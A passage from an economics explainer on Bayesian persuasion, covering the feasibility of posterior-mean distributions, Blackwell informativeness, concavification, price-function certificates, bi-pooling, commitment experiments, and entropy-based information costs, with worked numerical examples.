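| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.4375 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.125 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In Kamenica's statement of the 2016 result, every convex function between the two outer curves comes from some signal. The two curves meet at both ends, so any convex function between them must behave like the integral of a CDF. It starts at 0 and never falls below 0, so its slope is never negative. It ends at 1.5 and is never below the no-information curve, so its slope never exceeds 1.

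A proposed distribution with the prior's mean has to be checked only at the qualities themselves, which takes less work than the general integral test. Between neighbouring qualities the full-information curve is straight and the proposed curve is convex, so if the proposed curve is too high anywhere, it is too high at one of the qualities. By Jensen's inequality, the proposed curve never falls below the lower curve. For the running prior, a distribution on the range from 0 to 3 with mean 1.5 is therefore feasible if and only if c(1) ≤ 0.25 and c(2) ≤ 0.75.

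Lottery B from the previous section has the right mean but fails this check. It pays 0 with probability 0.3, so c(1) = 0.3. No signal can produce B because a buyer whose posterior mean is 0 must be certain that the quality is 0, and only a quarter of the items have that quality.

This is why the usual method for persuasion problems does not carry over directly to posterior means. When the sender chooses among distributions of whole beliefs, the only constraint is that they average to the prior, and he can find his best payoff by finding the smallest concave function above his payoff function. Kamenica warns that applying this method to posterior means gives wrong answers, because it allows distributions such as B.

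If a curve touches the full-information curve at x, no message mixes qualities below x with qualities above it. The inspector's curve does this at x = 1, where his fails contain only qualities 0 and 1, and his passes contain only qualities 1, 2 and 3. We can then treat the qualities on either side of 1 as separate problems, as long as we split the items of quality 1 correctly.

### Recovering a signal

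The graph shows that a signal exists but not what the signal is. To find one when there are finitely many states:

- Check that the distribution of posterior means is feasible.
- Find a posterior for each posterior mean, so that the posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, add up to the prior. Any sequence of spreads leading from the distribution of posterior means to the prior supplies them.
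- Work out the signal by using Bayes' rule in reverse: Pr(message given state) = Pr(state given message) × Pr(message) / Pr(state).
- Check that the probabilities of the messages sum to 1 in each state.

Suppose the messages "low" and "high" should be equally likely and produce posterior means of 1 and 2, respectively. The spreads in the previous section turned an outcome of 1 into quality 0 with probability 1/3, quality 1 with probability 1/2 and quality 3 with probability 1/6. Those are the posterior probabilities after "low". By Bayes' rule, the probability of "low" at quality 0 is (1/3 × 1/2)/(1/4) = 2/3. At qualities 1, 2 and 3 it is 1, 0 and 1/3.

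Blackwell's 1951 proof contains another way to find the posteriors, using a ruler. We extend a straight segment of the full-information curve until it meets the target's curve on both sides, then move all the target's probability between the meeting points out to those points. Extending the segment between 1 and 2 gives meeting points at 0.5 and 2.5. An outcome of 1 therefore becomes 0.5 with probability 3/4 and 2.5 with probability 1/4, while an outcome of 2 becomes 0.5 with probability 1/4 and 2.5 with probability 3/4. Repeating the step with the segments at either end of the full-information curve splits 0.5 evenly between qualities 0 and 1, and 2.5 evenly between qualities 2 and 3. The resulting signal is "low" with probability 3/4 for qualities 0 and 1, and with probability 1/4 for qualities 2 and 3.

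Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy (2025), in *Constructive Blackwell's Theorem*, give an explicit formula for the signal when the prior is continuous. The signal is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and h(θ), where θ is the state and h never decreases. A high number rules out low states, so the buyer learns a noisy lower bound on the state. They show that for every target whose curve lies strictly below the full-information curve between the endpoints, some h works, and they compute it from the two curves. They split the problem at any points in between where the curves touch.

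For example, if the state is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the target is a posterior mean of 1/3 or 2/3 with equal probability, then h is 1/4 for states up to 1/3 and 1 for higher states. Only states above 1/3 can produce a number above 1/4, so such a number gives a posterior mean of 2/3. States up to 1/3 always produce a number below 1/4, and higher states do so a quarter of the time, so a number below 1/4 gives a posterior mean of 1/3.

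Seeing several independent signals of this kind is equivalent to seeing a single one whose h is the product of theirs. In the example, two independent draws with h equal to 1/2 for low states and 1 for high states convey the same information as the single draw. So with a continuous prior, requiring a buyer to learn from several independent and identical reports doesn't limit which strictly interior targets are feasible. Arieli and colleagues contrast this with two-state models, where a sender's best signal usually has two messages and no set of independent reports can reproduce it.

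### Two signals with the same posterior means

The two methods above found different signals for the same target, and there are infinitely many more. With four states and two messages, a signal consists of four probabilities of "low", one for each state, and the target imposes only two equations on them. The two signals below show how different the solutions can be. The parity signal sends "low" for qualities 0 and 2 and "high" for qualities 1 and 3. The noisy signal can send either message in every state, but it is more likely to send "low" when quality is lower.

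| Quality | Parity: chance of "low" | Noisy: chance of "low" | Parity: posterior after "low" | Noisy: posterior after "low" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 5/6 | 1/2 | 5/12 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/12 |

Under both signals, the chances of "low" across the four states sum to 2, so "low" has probability 2/4 = 1/2. The posterior mean after "low" is (0 + 2)/2 = 1 for the parity signal and 1/4 + 2/4 + 3/12 = 1 for the noisy signal. Since the prior mean is 1.5, the posterior mean after "high" must be 2 for both, so the two signals have the same curve.

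Green and Stokey write Blackwell's noise condition in matrix form, which makes it easy to check. Each signal is a matrix with a row for each state and a column for each message. Signal B is a noisy version of signal A if multiplying A's matrix by a matrix of transition probabilities gives B's matrix. Two states with identical rows in A's matrix must then have identical rows in B's.

Neither signal can be made by adding noise to the other, because adding noise to a signal keeps identical rows identical. The parity signal has identical rows for qualities 0 and 2, but the noisy signal reports "low" with probability 5/6 for one and 1/2 for the other. The noisy signal has identical rows for qualities 1 and 2, but the parity signal always distinguishes them.

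By Blackwell's theorem, some people must then prefer the parity signal and others the noisy one. The table shows the average gain or utility of three buyers. The risk-neutral buyer can buy the good at a price of 1.5. The square-root buyer chooses between the good and a guaranteed quality of 1. The threshold buyer values the good at 1 if its quality is at least 2 and at 0 otherwise, and can buy it at a price of 0.5.

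| Buyer | No signal | Parity signal | Noisy signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk-neutral (gain) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Square-root (utility) | 1.037 | 1.183 | 1.163 |
| Threshold (gain) | 0 | 0 | 0.083 |

The threshold buyer learns nothing from the parity signal, because one good in each group is good enough and the other is not. The square-root buyer learns more from it, because "high" rules out quality 0. Both signals reduce variance by the same expected amount. Mensch and Malik (2024), in *Posterior-Mean Separable Costs of Information Acquisition*, note that this amount equals the variance of the posterior means, which is 0.25 for both signals, although the signals need not cost the same to produce.

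A signal can also have posterior means that are strictly further apart than another signal's without being more informative. Suppose one in twenty of the parity signal's messages is flipped at random. Its posterior means move inward to 1.05 and 1.95, so the noisy signal, whose posterior means are 1 and 2, now has the higher curve. The square-root buyer still prefers the flipped parity signal, which gives an average utility of 1.167, compared with 1.163 for the noisy signal.

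This contradicts the claim in Kamenica's survey that one signal is more informative than another, in Blackwell's sense, if and only if its curve is at least as high. The claim is correct for two states, the case Blackwell treated in 1951. If quality can only be 0 or 3, a posterior mean of 2 means that quality 3 has probability 2/3, so the mean determines the whole belief. With three or more states, a more informative signal still has a curve at least as high, but a signal with a curve at least as high may not be more informative.

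Curello and Sinander (2026), in *The comparative statics of persuasion*, call a signal more informative if its posterior means are more spread out, and note that this is not the standard Blackwell order. Their order ranks signals only for people whose payoff from each action is linear in the state. Auction theorists call this weaker ranking "integral precision", a term that *Positive dependence of signals* connects with a 2010 paper by Ganuza and Penalva.

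Signals with the same curve are worth the same to people of that kind, so replacing a signal with its curve loses nothing for them. If the sender's payoff also depends only on the receiver's posterior mean, he is indifferent between those signals too, and a modeller can pick whichever is easiest to describe.

### When the mean is not enough

Curello and Sinander point out that if payoffs depend on the expected value of some function of the state, a modeller can keep the method by treating that function as the state. For the square-root buyer, the state becomes the square root of quality, and her posterior means are 0.71 and 1.37 under the parity signal and 0.75 and 1.33 under the noisy one. The two signals no longer have the same curve, and the parity signal's is higher, which agrees with her preference. For the threshold buyer, the state becomes 1 for qualities 2 and 3 and 0 otherwise. Each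 redefinition works for only one kind of buyer, so a seller who faces both has to keep track of two numbers for each message.

A sender's payoff can also depend on which items receive which message. Under the parity signal, an item of quality 2 gets a message that implies an average quality of 1, while an item of quality 1 gets a message that implies an average quality of 2. A grading agency that wants better items to look better would reject this signal, even though it has the same curve as the noisy signal. Arieli and colleagues give two examples where the choice between signals with equal posterior means affects outcomes: persuasion with state-dependent payoffs and the design of recommendation systems.

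Some decisions depend on the median or another quantile of the belief instead of its mean, which changes the set of feasible distributions. A belief has 0 as a median if it gives quality 0 a probability of at least one half. An inspector can group the quarter of items that have quality 0 with an equal number of better ones, so that half of all items have a posterior median of 0. The posterior mean can be 0 for at most a quarter of the items, because a group's mean is 0 only if every item in it has quality 0. Yang and Zentefis (2023) characterise the distributions of posterior quantiles that a signal can produce, using increasing functions between two fixed bounds instead of the convex functions used for posterior means.

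With several dimensions, the feasible distributions of posterior means are still those that give every convex function an average no higher than the prior does, but there is no longer a short test for this. In one dimension, as Augias and Uhe explain, we can build every convex function from simple ones made of two straight pieces, so the integral test checks only those. In two or more dimensions, the basic building blocks are so varied that they come arbitrarily close to every convex function, so no short list of them is enough.

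A proposed distribution of posterior means can pass the test in each dimension separately even though no signal can produce it. Suppose a good is equally likely to be durable but plain or stylish but fragile, and we score durability and style as 0 or 1. Under the proposed distribution, both posterior means are 1 half the time and 0 the other half. Each attribute passes its own test because its posterior mean has the same distribution as its score. But the two scores always sum to 1, so their posterior means must too, and no signal can produce this distribution.

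With finitely many states and a fixed list of posterior means, a modeller can still check feasibility with a linear-programming solver. The unknowns are the probabilities of each message in each state, which must be nonnegative and satisfy a set of linear equations. The solver either finds a signal or reports that none exists. Unlike the two curves in one dimension, it does not show all the feasible distributions.

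## Choosing what to reveal when information is free

A sender who can design any signal at no cost has to choose among the feasible distributions of beliefs. He, or a modeller working out what he would do, can proceed in four steps:

- Write the sender's payoff as a function of the receiver's posterior, by finding the action she takes at each posterior and what that action is worth to him.
- Check whether this payoff depends only on the posterior mean.
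- If it doesn't, or if there are only two states, use concavification. If it does, look for the best mean-preserving contraction of the prior, using the shape of the payoff to guess its form.
- Certify the answer by finding a price function, which puts a ceiling on what any signal can earn.

### Concavification and the prosecutor

The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He and the judge both start with a probability of guilt of 0.3. The judge values a just verdict at 1 and an unjust one at 0, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is above 0.5 and, by assumption, also when it is exactly 0.5. The prosecutor's payoff is therefore 0 when her posterior is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise.

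With no investigation, the judge always acquits. If the investigation reveals the whole truth, she convicts 30 percent of the time. The prosecutor's best investigation returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. The probability of a "guilty" report is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, and half of those reports are correct, so the judge convicts after each one. She convicts 60 percent of defendants even though she knows that 70 percent are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

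To find this signal, we plot the prosecutor's payoff against the judge's posterior. A signal with two messages corresponds to two points on the graph. Because the posteriors average to the prior, 0.3, the prosecutor's average payoff is the height at 0.3 of the straight line between those points. His highest possible average payoff is therefore the height at 0.3 of the smallest concave function that is nowhere below his payoff, which Kamenica and Gentzkow call the concave closure. Here it rises in a straight line from 0 at a posterior of 0 to 1 at a posterior of 0.5, then stays flat, so its height at 0.3 is 0.6. The best signal produces the posteriors at the ends of the sloping segment, 0 and 0.5, and we can use Bayes' rule to work out the signal from them.

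Two features of this solution hold much more widely. When the judge acquits, which is the action the prosecutor likes least, she is certain that it is correct. If some guilty defendants were getting "innocent" reports, he could switch them to "guilty" and gain convictions. And when she convicts, she is only just willing to. If she strictly preferred to convict, he could add a few more innocent defendants to the "guilty" group and she would still convict.

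Sometimes the shape of the sender's payoff determines how much he should reveal, and no calculation is needed. If the payoff is concave in the posterior, he should reveal nothing, and if it is convex, he should reveal everything. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that when the receiver has finitely many actions, a sender who has any information he would want to share can gain from persuasion, except in the rare case where the receiver is exactly indifferent at the prior.

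With two states, a signal with two messages is always enough. But *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management* (2026) warns that a small change in the model can move the points where the concave closure touches the payoff, making the amount of information revealed jump. Suppose the judge would impose a heavier sentence, worth k to the prosecutor, if she were certain of guilt. The investigation above is still the best one when k is slightly below 2, but the prosecutor should reveal everything once k rises slightly above 2.

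### The price function

The graph for concavification needs one horizontal axis for each state beyond the first, so it is hard to use with more than three states. When only the posterior mean matters, one horizontal axis is enough, but the test for an optimum changes.

Suppose the good's quality is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and the buyer buys if its expected quality is at least 2. The seller earns 1 from a sale. If he reveals the quality, she buys half the time. If he reveals only whether the quality is 0, the expected quality when it is not 0 is 2, so she buys three quarters of the time.

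To check that no signal does better, we can use a method that Dworczak and Martini (2019), in *The Simple Economics of Optimal Persuasion*, developed. It requires a function p that is convex and never below the seller's payoff. For any signal,

average payoff ≤ average of p over the posterior means ≤ average of p over the true qualities

The first inequality holds because p is at least as large as the payoff everywhere. The second holds because the prior is a mean-preserving spread of the posterior means and p is convex. The average of p over the prior is therefore an upper bound on the expected payoff from any signal. In the example we can use p(x) = x/2, which is at least 0 everywhere and at least 1 when x is 2 or more. Its average is (0 + 0.5 + 1 + 1.5)/4 = 0.75. The seller already earns this much, so his signal is optimal.

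Dworczak and Martini interpret p as prices. The sender is a consumer who owns the prior and trades it for posterior means, and a firm can produce new posterior means by pooling states. If quality 1.5 cost more than the average price of qualities 1 and 2, the firm could buy equal amounts of those two, pool them, and sell the result at a profit. If no such pooling is profitable, p is convex.

At an optimum both inequalities become equalities, which helps in finding p. The function p must equal the payoff at every posterior mean the signal produces, and it must be a straight line over any interval of states that a message pools.

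Applying concavification to the mean would also have given 0.75 here, but only because exactly the right number of items have quality 0. If the buyer insists on an expected quality of 2.2, the concave closure at 1.5 is 1.5/2.2 = 0.68. To achieve it, 32 percent of items would need a posterior mean of 0, which is impossible because only 25 percent have quality 0. The best signal is a pass-or-fail inspection in which passed items have an average quality of exactly 2.2, so the buyer buys five times in eight. The price function is 0 up to quality 1 and (x − 1)/1.2 above it, and averages (0 + 0 + 0.83 + 1.67)/4 = 0.625. Although the concave closure over the mean overstates what the seller can earn here, Kamenica and Gentzkow show that it can be used to determine whether a sender can gain from persuasion at all.

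*The Persuasion Duality* (Dworczak and Kolotilin, 2023) extends the certificate to problems where the payoff depends on the whole belief. It assigns a price to each state, and the price of a posterior is the average price of the states under it. In the prosecutor's problem, the price can be 0 for innocence and 2 for guilt. A posterior probability of guilt μ then has price 2μ, which is never less than his payoff, and the prior has price 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. With finitely many states, prices that certify the optimum always exist. With infinitely many, they may not, but they do if the payoff cannot change too fast as the belief changes.

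### Bi-pooling

We need a candidate signal before we can certify one, and we can narrow the search because the sender's average payoff is linear in the distribution of posterior means. If a feasible distribution is a mixture of two other feasible ones, one of those two is at least as good for him. So he need only consider extreme points, which are the feasible distributions that are not mixtures of other feasible ones.

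Arieli, Babichenko, Smorodinsky and Yamashita (2023) and Kleiner, Moldovanu and Strack (2021) described the extreme points when the state is a single number. The range of states splits into intervals. On each interval, the signal either reveals the state, pools all the states into one posterior mean, or pools them into two (bi-pooling).

Suppose the state is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A customer orders nothing if her posterior mean is below 1/3, one unit if it is at least 1/3 but below 2/3, and two units if it is at least 2/3. The seller earns 1 per unit. His best distribution puts equal probability on posterior means of 1/3 and 2/3, which earns him 1.5 on average. The price function 3x is never below his payoff and also averages 1.5, so he cannot earn more. The signal with a noisy lower bound, described earlier, produces this distribution.

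Under a simpler policy, called a monotone partition, the seller cuts the range into intervals and announces which one contains the state. In this example, monotone partitions earn at most 4/3. The seller can earn this by pooling everything above 1/3 and selling two units two thirds of the time, or by pooling everything below 2/3, selling one unit there and two units above it. Malamud and Schrimpf (2021) note in *Persuasion by Dimension Reduction* that, in one dimension, monotone partitions are not always enough, but bi-pooling is.

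Bi-pooling helps here because the same straight line touches the payoff at both 1/3 and 2/3. Dworczak and Martini found the exact condition on the payoff under which a monotone partition is optimal for every continuous prior on an interval, and that condition rules out a line touching the payoff at two points in this way.

These results also limit how many messages a modeller has to consider. *Mixtures of Mean-Preserving Contractions* (2019) shows that n messages are enough if only the mean matters and the prior has n states. *The Extreme Points of Fusions* (2024) shows that m posterior means are enough if the receiver has m actions, even when the state has several dimensions.

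In one dimension, a sender who hides anything pools whole intervals of states, but Malamud and Schrimpf find that with more dimensions and a continuous prior, each message pools a set so thin that it has probability zero. Suppose the sender's payoff is the product of two posterior means, x and y. Since xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, his payoff is convex in the sum and concave in the difference. He wants to reveal as much as possible about the sum and as little as possible about the difference. Dworczak and Kolotilin show that he should sometimes reveal just the sum, so that each message pools a line of states with the same sum. *Convex Order and Moment Persuasion* (2026) also contains an example where revealing the sum is the only optimal choice.

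### When a cutoff is enough

Many applied models have a simpler solution because the sender's payoff is S-shaped, meaning convex up to some point and concave after it. One example is when the seller doesn't know the buyer's threshold and thinks it is probably somewhere in the middle. With an S-shaped payoff, the sender does best to reveal all states below a cutoff and pool all states above it. Economists call this upper censorship, and Curello and Sinander credit the result to Kolotilin (2014).

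Let a be the cutoff, b the mean of the states above it, and u the sender's payoff. The condition for the optimal cutoff is

(u(b) − u(a)) / (b − a) = u′(b)

so the straight line from the payoff at a to the payoff at b has to be tangent to the payoff at b. The price function follows the payoff up to a and the tangent line after it.

As an example, let quality be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the buyer's threshold t have density 6t(1 − t), which peaks at one half. The probability that she buys at a posterior mean of x is then 3x² − 2x³. The condition gives a = 1/4 and b = 5/8. The seller reveals any quality below 1/4 and otherwise says only that it is higher. He sells with probability 0.526, compared with 0.5 if he reveals everything or nothing. The signals for a known threshold are a limiting case, in which it doesn't matter what he says about the items the buyer rejects.

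If the payoff is concave and then convex, the reverse argument applies, so the sender should pool the states below a cutoff and reveal those above it. A seller would face this payoff if most buyers were either very easy or very hard to please.

### What happens when the sender's payoff changes

Curello and Sinander show that a sender does not always reveal more when his payoff becomes more convex, even though a convex payoff calls for full disclosure and a concave one for none.

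They define a weak sense of "more convex", called "coarsely more convex". The definition looks at pairs of posterior means where, under the old payoff, the sender does at least as well by splitting any mean between the two into that pair. The new payoff is coarsely more convex if, for every such pair, he still does at least as well with each split, and does strictly better with each split that was strictly better before. Adding a convex function to the payoff makes it coarsely more convex, as does making the sender less risk-averse. A coarsely more convex payoff never leads him to choose a strictly less informative signal, whatever the prior, and no weaker condition guarantees this. Here, a more informative signal is one that spreads the posterior means more.

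In the example with the uncertain threshold, suppose the seller also gains x² at each posterior mean x, perhaps because he shares some of the buyer's benefit from choosing well. His payoff becomes 4x² − 2x³, and the cutoff rises from 1/4 to 1/2, so he reveals everything he revealed before and more.

But some pairs of signals cannot be ranked, so a signal that is not strictly less informative may not be more informative either. To guarantee a more informative signal for every prior, Curello and Sinander need the original payoff to have what they call the crater property. This means that wherever the payoff is concave, then convex, then concave again, a tangent to the first concave stretch and a tangent to the last must cross on or below the graph. S-shaped payoffs meet the condition automatically because they have no such concave-convex-concave region.

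When the property fails, a sender may at first tell the receiver only whether the state is above some level X. If his payoff from low posterior means then becomes larger and more convex, he may switch to revealing states exactly up to a cutoff below X and pooling the rest. The receiver then learns more about low states but can no longer tell states just below X from states above it. Curello and Sinander also find that, outside trivial cases, nothing general can be said when the prior changes instead of the payoff, or when payoffs depend on more than one feature of the belief.

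### Limits on how much the sender can reveal

A regulator may require a minimum of disclosure, or the best available test may be imperfect. The integrated CDF of a feasible signal then has to lie between two new curves, one for the least informative signal allowed and one for the most informative. Augias and Uhe call the set of convex functions between two such curves a convex function interval. They describe its extreme points and give conditions for checking that a given extreme point is optimal.

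If the only limit is a cap on how informative the signal can be, the most informative signal allowed takes the place of the prior. Suppose again that the best test only separates qualities 0 and 1 from 2 and 3, so the state is effectively 0.5 or 2.5. If the buyer's threshold is 2, the seller can pool all the better items with a third of the worse ones. The buyer then buys two thirds of the time, compared with three quarters if better tests exist. The price function (x − 0.5)/1.5 certifies that two thirds is the maximum. It only has to work for posterior means from 0.5 to 2.5, the range that the cap allows.

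Now suppose there is no cap, but a regulator requires the posterior means to be at least as spread out as the pass-or-fail inspector's. The curve must then be at least 0.625 at quality 2, and the prior keeps it at or below 0.25 at quality 1, so it must rise by at least 0.375 between them. Since the curve is convex, its slope just below 2 is at least 0.375, and this slope is the probability that the buyer does not buy. The seller can therefore sell at most 62.5 percent of the time, and he achieves this by hiring the inspector. For S-shaped payoffs, Augias and Uhe prove that requiring a greater minimum spread shrinks the range of states that the sender pools.

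### Commitment

All these solutions assume that the sender cannot change or hide a result. If the prosecutor saw the result privately and could report whatever he liked, he would report "guilty" every time. The judge would know this, so her posterior would stay at 0.3 and she would always acquit.

Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, proves a general version. A sender who always wants a higher action, cares about nothing else and faces no constraint on what he says cannot persuade a rational receiver. Persuasion requires dropping at least one of these conditions, and letting the sender commit is only one way to do that. Lies may be costly, the two sides may share some interests, the receiver may be able to check the message, or the sender may care about his reputation. Little argues that models with commitment are not well suited to explaining most of what researchers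 observe about election campaigns, partisan media and lobbying.

Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the commitment assumption case by case. In the United States, the Supreme Court's ruling in *Brady v. Maryland* requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Medical researchers must register a trial before enrolling anyone if they want a major journal to consider it. A drinks company that runs a public taste test can't hide the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that the outcome is the same if the sender can withhold results but not falsify them, as long as the receiver knows which signal the sender chose. Even if the sender can't commit, the solution gives an upper limit on what the sender could gain from any form of communication, which is useful if the limit is small.

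### Testing commitment in the laboratory

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, varied the sender's power to commit in an experiment with 384 students at New York University. The computer draws a ball from an urn with two blue balls and one red one. The receiver guesses the colour and earns $2 if she is right. The sender earns $2 if the receiver guesses red.

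The sender first announced a rule that set the probability of each message for each colour. He then saw the ball and could privately revise the rule. The message came from the announced rule with a probability of 20, 80 or 100 percent, depending on the group, and from the revised rule otherwise. In half the groups, senders could send any message. In the other half, messages were verifiable, so a sender could stay silent but could not lie about the ball's colour. Each student played 25 rounds with changing partners, and the analysis uses the last ten.

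With full commitment and no verification, this is the prosecutor's problem with a prior of 1/3. The sender should always say "red" when the ball is red and say it half the time when the ball is blue. Under verification, he can achieve the same outcome by always staying silent when the ball is red and staying silent half the time when it is blue.

With little commitment, theory predicts that if messages are unverifiable, the sender will always say "red" and the receiver will ignore him. If messages are verifiable, the sender will reveal every red ball, so the receiver can infer from silence that the ball is blue and will always learn its colour. The table shows how much information senders conveyed, measured by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess that a Bayesian receiver would make.

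| Chance that the announced rule applies | Unverifiable, predicted | Unverifiable, observed | Verifiable, predicted | Verifiable, observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Commitment changed the amount of information in the predicted direction under both rules. When the announced rule applied 80 percent of the time and messages were unverifiable, senders' announced rules scored 0.43 and their private revisions scored 0.02, so on average senders understood what commitment was for.

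The effects of commitment were smaller than predicted, however. Raising commitment from 20 to 100 percent produced 68 percent of the predicted change when messages were unverifiable and 26 percent when they were verifiable. With full commitment, the two rules should have produced the same amount of information, but the correlations were 0.34 for unverifiable messages and 0.77 for verifiable ones.

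Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this gap to senders who behave as if they could not commit, which they call commitment blindness. In the groups with 80 percent commitment, about 30 percent of strategies fit this pattern when messages were unverifiable, and 33 percent did when messages were verifiable. A dislike of lying would not explain the gap, because it would have made senders more informative when messages were unverifiable, and they were less informative than predicted. A statistical model that allows for different types of sender and for random mistakes reproduced 70 to 80 percent of the gap. However, Fréchette and colleagues fitted the sender types separately to each group's data, so this result checks whether the explanation is large enough but does not test it independently. The version published in 2022 reports the same conclusions.

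This suggests that the direction of the theory's predictions is more reliable than their size. An otherwise rational sender may also be earning less than they could, and a rule that makes messages verifiable may produce more information than the theory implies.

### Receivers who start elsewhere or update differently

The prosecutor's signal leaves the judge exactly at her threshold, so a small error about her prior can make it fail. If her prior is 0.25 instead of 0.3, her posterior after a "guilty" report is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.75 × 3/7) = 0.44, and she acquits everyone. A cautious prosecutor could report "guilty" for only one in three innocent defendants. A judge with either prior would convict after that report, and at his own prior of 0.3 he would expect a conviction rate of 53 percent. This is 7 percentage points below the 60 percent he expects from the original signal, but he would still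 get convictions if her prior were 0.25.

The receivers in the experiment did not follow Bayes' rule closely either. Most behaved as if they had their own threshold, and they were more likely to guess red when the evidence for red was stronger. This smooths out the sender's payoff, as the buyer's uncertain threshold did for the seller. Fréchette and colleagues calculated that, with full commitment, the best response to these receivers was to reveal more than the theory recommends. The informativeness score would have been 0.60 for unverifiable messages and 0.75 for verifiable ones, rather than the theory's 0.50. The sender would still do best by hiding something, so the main prediction holds even when receivers are only roughly rational.

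### Telling from data whether a sender is persuading

In the experiment, the researchers knew what the sender wanted. Outside the laboratory, an analyst often sees only what the receiver chose. *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (Mensch, 2026) gives conditions for deciding whether such choices could come from a sender who persuades optimally. The analyst must know the prior and the receiver's payoffs, and observe how often she takes each action in each state. The analyst can then work out her average belief when she takes each action.

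Mensch proves that the data are consistent with optimal persuasion if and only if they meet two conditions:

- Each action is the best one for the receiver at the average belief that goes with it.
- There is no other set of posteriors that leads to the same actions in each state with the same probabilities, on average across the menus she faced, but leaves her at the prior some of the time when the original set did not.

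Mensch assumes that the sender provides information only if he strictly gains from it. This rules out a sender who is indifferent between all actions, whose preferences would be consistent with any behavior. When the sender does provide information, leaving the receiver at the prior is worse for him than his best signal. A signal that sometimes leaves the receiver at the prior is therefore not optimal, because the sender could do better by dropping that part.

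In Mensch's example there are two states and the prior is 0.5. The sender's signal gives the receiver a posterior of 0.4 with probability 3/4 and 0.8 with probability 1/4. At 0.4 she takes an action that she would also take at any posterior from 0.2 to 0.6. We can therefore split 0.4 into 0.2 with probability 1/3 and 0.5 with probability 2/3 without changing what she does in either state, so the new signal is as good for the sender as the original. It leaves her at the prior half the time and otherwise gives her posteriors of 0.2 and 0.8 with equal odds. If the sender gains from the original signal, he must gain more from one that always gives her 0.2 or 0.8 with equal odds. So no sender who gains from persuasion would choose 0.4 and 0.8, whatever his preferences.

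An analyst who assumes that the sender cares only about the action, and not the state, can apply a stricter test, in which the alternative signal only has to keep the overall probability of each action the same. Suppose a judge with a prior of 0.3 convicts half of all defendants, with a posterior of 0.6 when she convicts and 0 when she acquits. These data pass the general test, because they fit a prosecutor who wants the guilty convicted and is indifferent about the innocent. They fail the stricter test, because a signal could produce as many convictions at a posterior of 0.5 and leave the judge at her prior for one defendant in six. The conviction rate among the other five sixths would then be 60 percent, the same rate that a prosecutor who wanted only convictions would have achieved across all defendants.

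## Choosing a cost function for information

A prosecutor who pays for his own investigation can't work out his payoff from the judge's belief alone, because a DNA test and a conversation with a neighbour might both lead her to put the probability of guilt at 0.5 but cost very different amounts. Concavification needs a single payoff at each posterior, so it doesn't work with an arbitrary cost function. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's example, a signal reports each of two states correctly with some probability, and its cost is the sum of the two probabilities. A signal that is always right then costs 2 and one that is always wrong costs 0, although both reveal the state to anyone who knows how they work.

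### Putting a price on each posterior

The method works again if the cost is posterior-separable, meaning that each posterior has its own price:

cost of a signal = Σ Pr(message) × price of the posterior after that message

The cost function assigns each posterior a cost that is zero at the prior, never negative, and convex. A signal's cost is the average of these costs over the posteriors it produces. By Blackwell's theorem, convexity ensures that a more informative signal never costs less. The sender's net payoff is the average over posteriors of his payoff minus the cost, so he can concavify that difference to find an optimal signal. According to *When and what to learn in a changing world* (2025), some optimal signal then has no more messages than there are states.

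Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and John Leahy, who introduced this class, also defined a narrower one, called uniformly posterior-separable. Its prices come from a single concave measure of uncertainty, Φ:

cost of a signal = Φ(prior) − average of Φ(posterior)

With such a cost, learning in stages costs the same as learning everything at once, because the uncertainty left after one stage is the starting point of the next and cancels out of the sum. Liang notes that outside this narrower class, the total cost of two signals can depend on their order.

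We can set the cost of each posterior equal to the gap, at that posterior, between Φ and its tangent at the prior. The simpler difference Φ(prior) − Φ(posterior) doesn't work because it is negative when the posterior has more uncertainty than the prior. Using the tangent adds a term to this difference that averages to zero over the posteriors, so the total cost doesn't change.

Liang also describes a result by Alexander Frankel and Emir Kamenica that helps us judge a proposed Φ. Any concave Φ that is zero under certainty equals the loss from not knowing the state in some decision problem. Variance is this loss for someone who must guess a number and is penalized by the squared error. Entropy is this loss for a forecaster who announces probabilities and is scored by the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened.

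### Entropy cost

The economist Christopher Sims proposed the most common choice of Φ in 2003, in work on limited attention. It is Shannon entropy:

H(q) = −Σ q(state) × ln q(state)

The entropy cost of a signal is a constant κ times the expected fall in entropy, H. In the running example, the prior has four equally likely qualities, so its entropy is ln 4 = 1.386 nats. Entropy falls to 1.055 after a pass and 0.637 after a fail, or 0.898 on average, so the pass-or-fail inspection costs 0.488κ.

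One justification for entropy is Aleksandr Khinchin's theorem that, up to a scale factor, entropy is the only measure of uncertainty that is continuous, is highest when all states are equally likely, ignores states with probability zero, and satisfies a chain rule. Under the chain rule, the uncertainty about two things equals the uncertainty about the first plus the expected uncertainty about the second once the first is known.

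Economists also use entropy cost because it makes behaviour easy to calculate. Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto (2026), in *Modeling information acquisition*, review the standard result, due to Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay among others. If u(a, θ) is the payoff from action a in state θ, the best signal leads to the choice probabilities

Pr(a given θ) = Pr(a) × exp(u(a, θ)/κ) / Σ Pr(b) × exp(u(b, θ)/κ)

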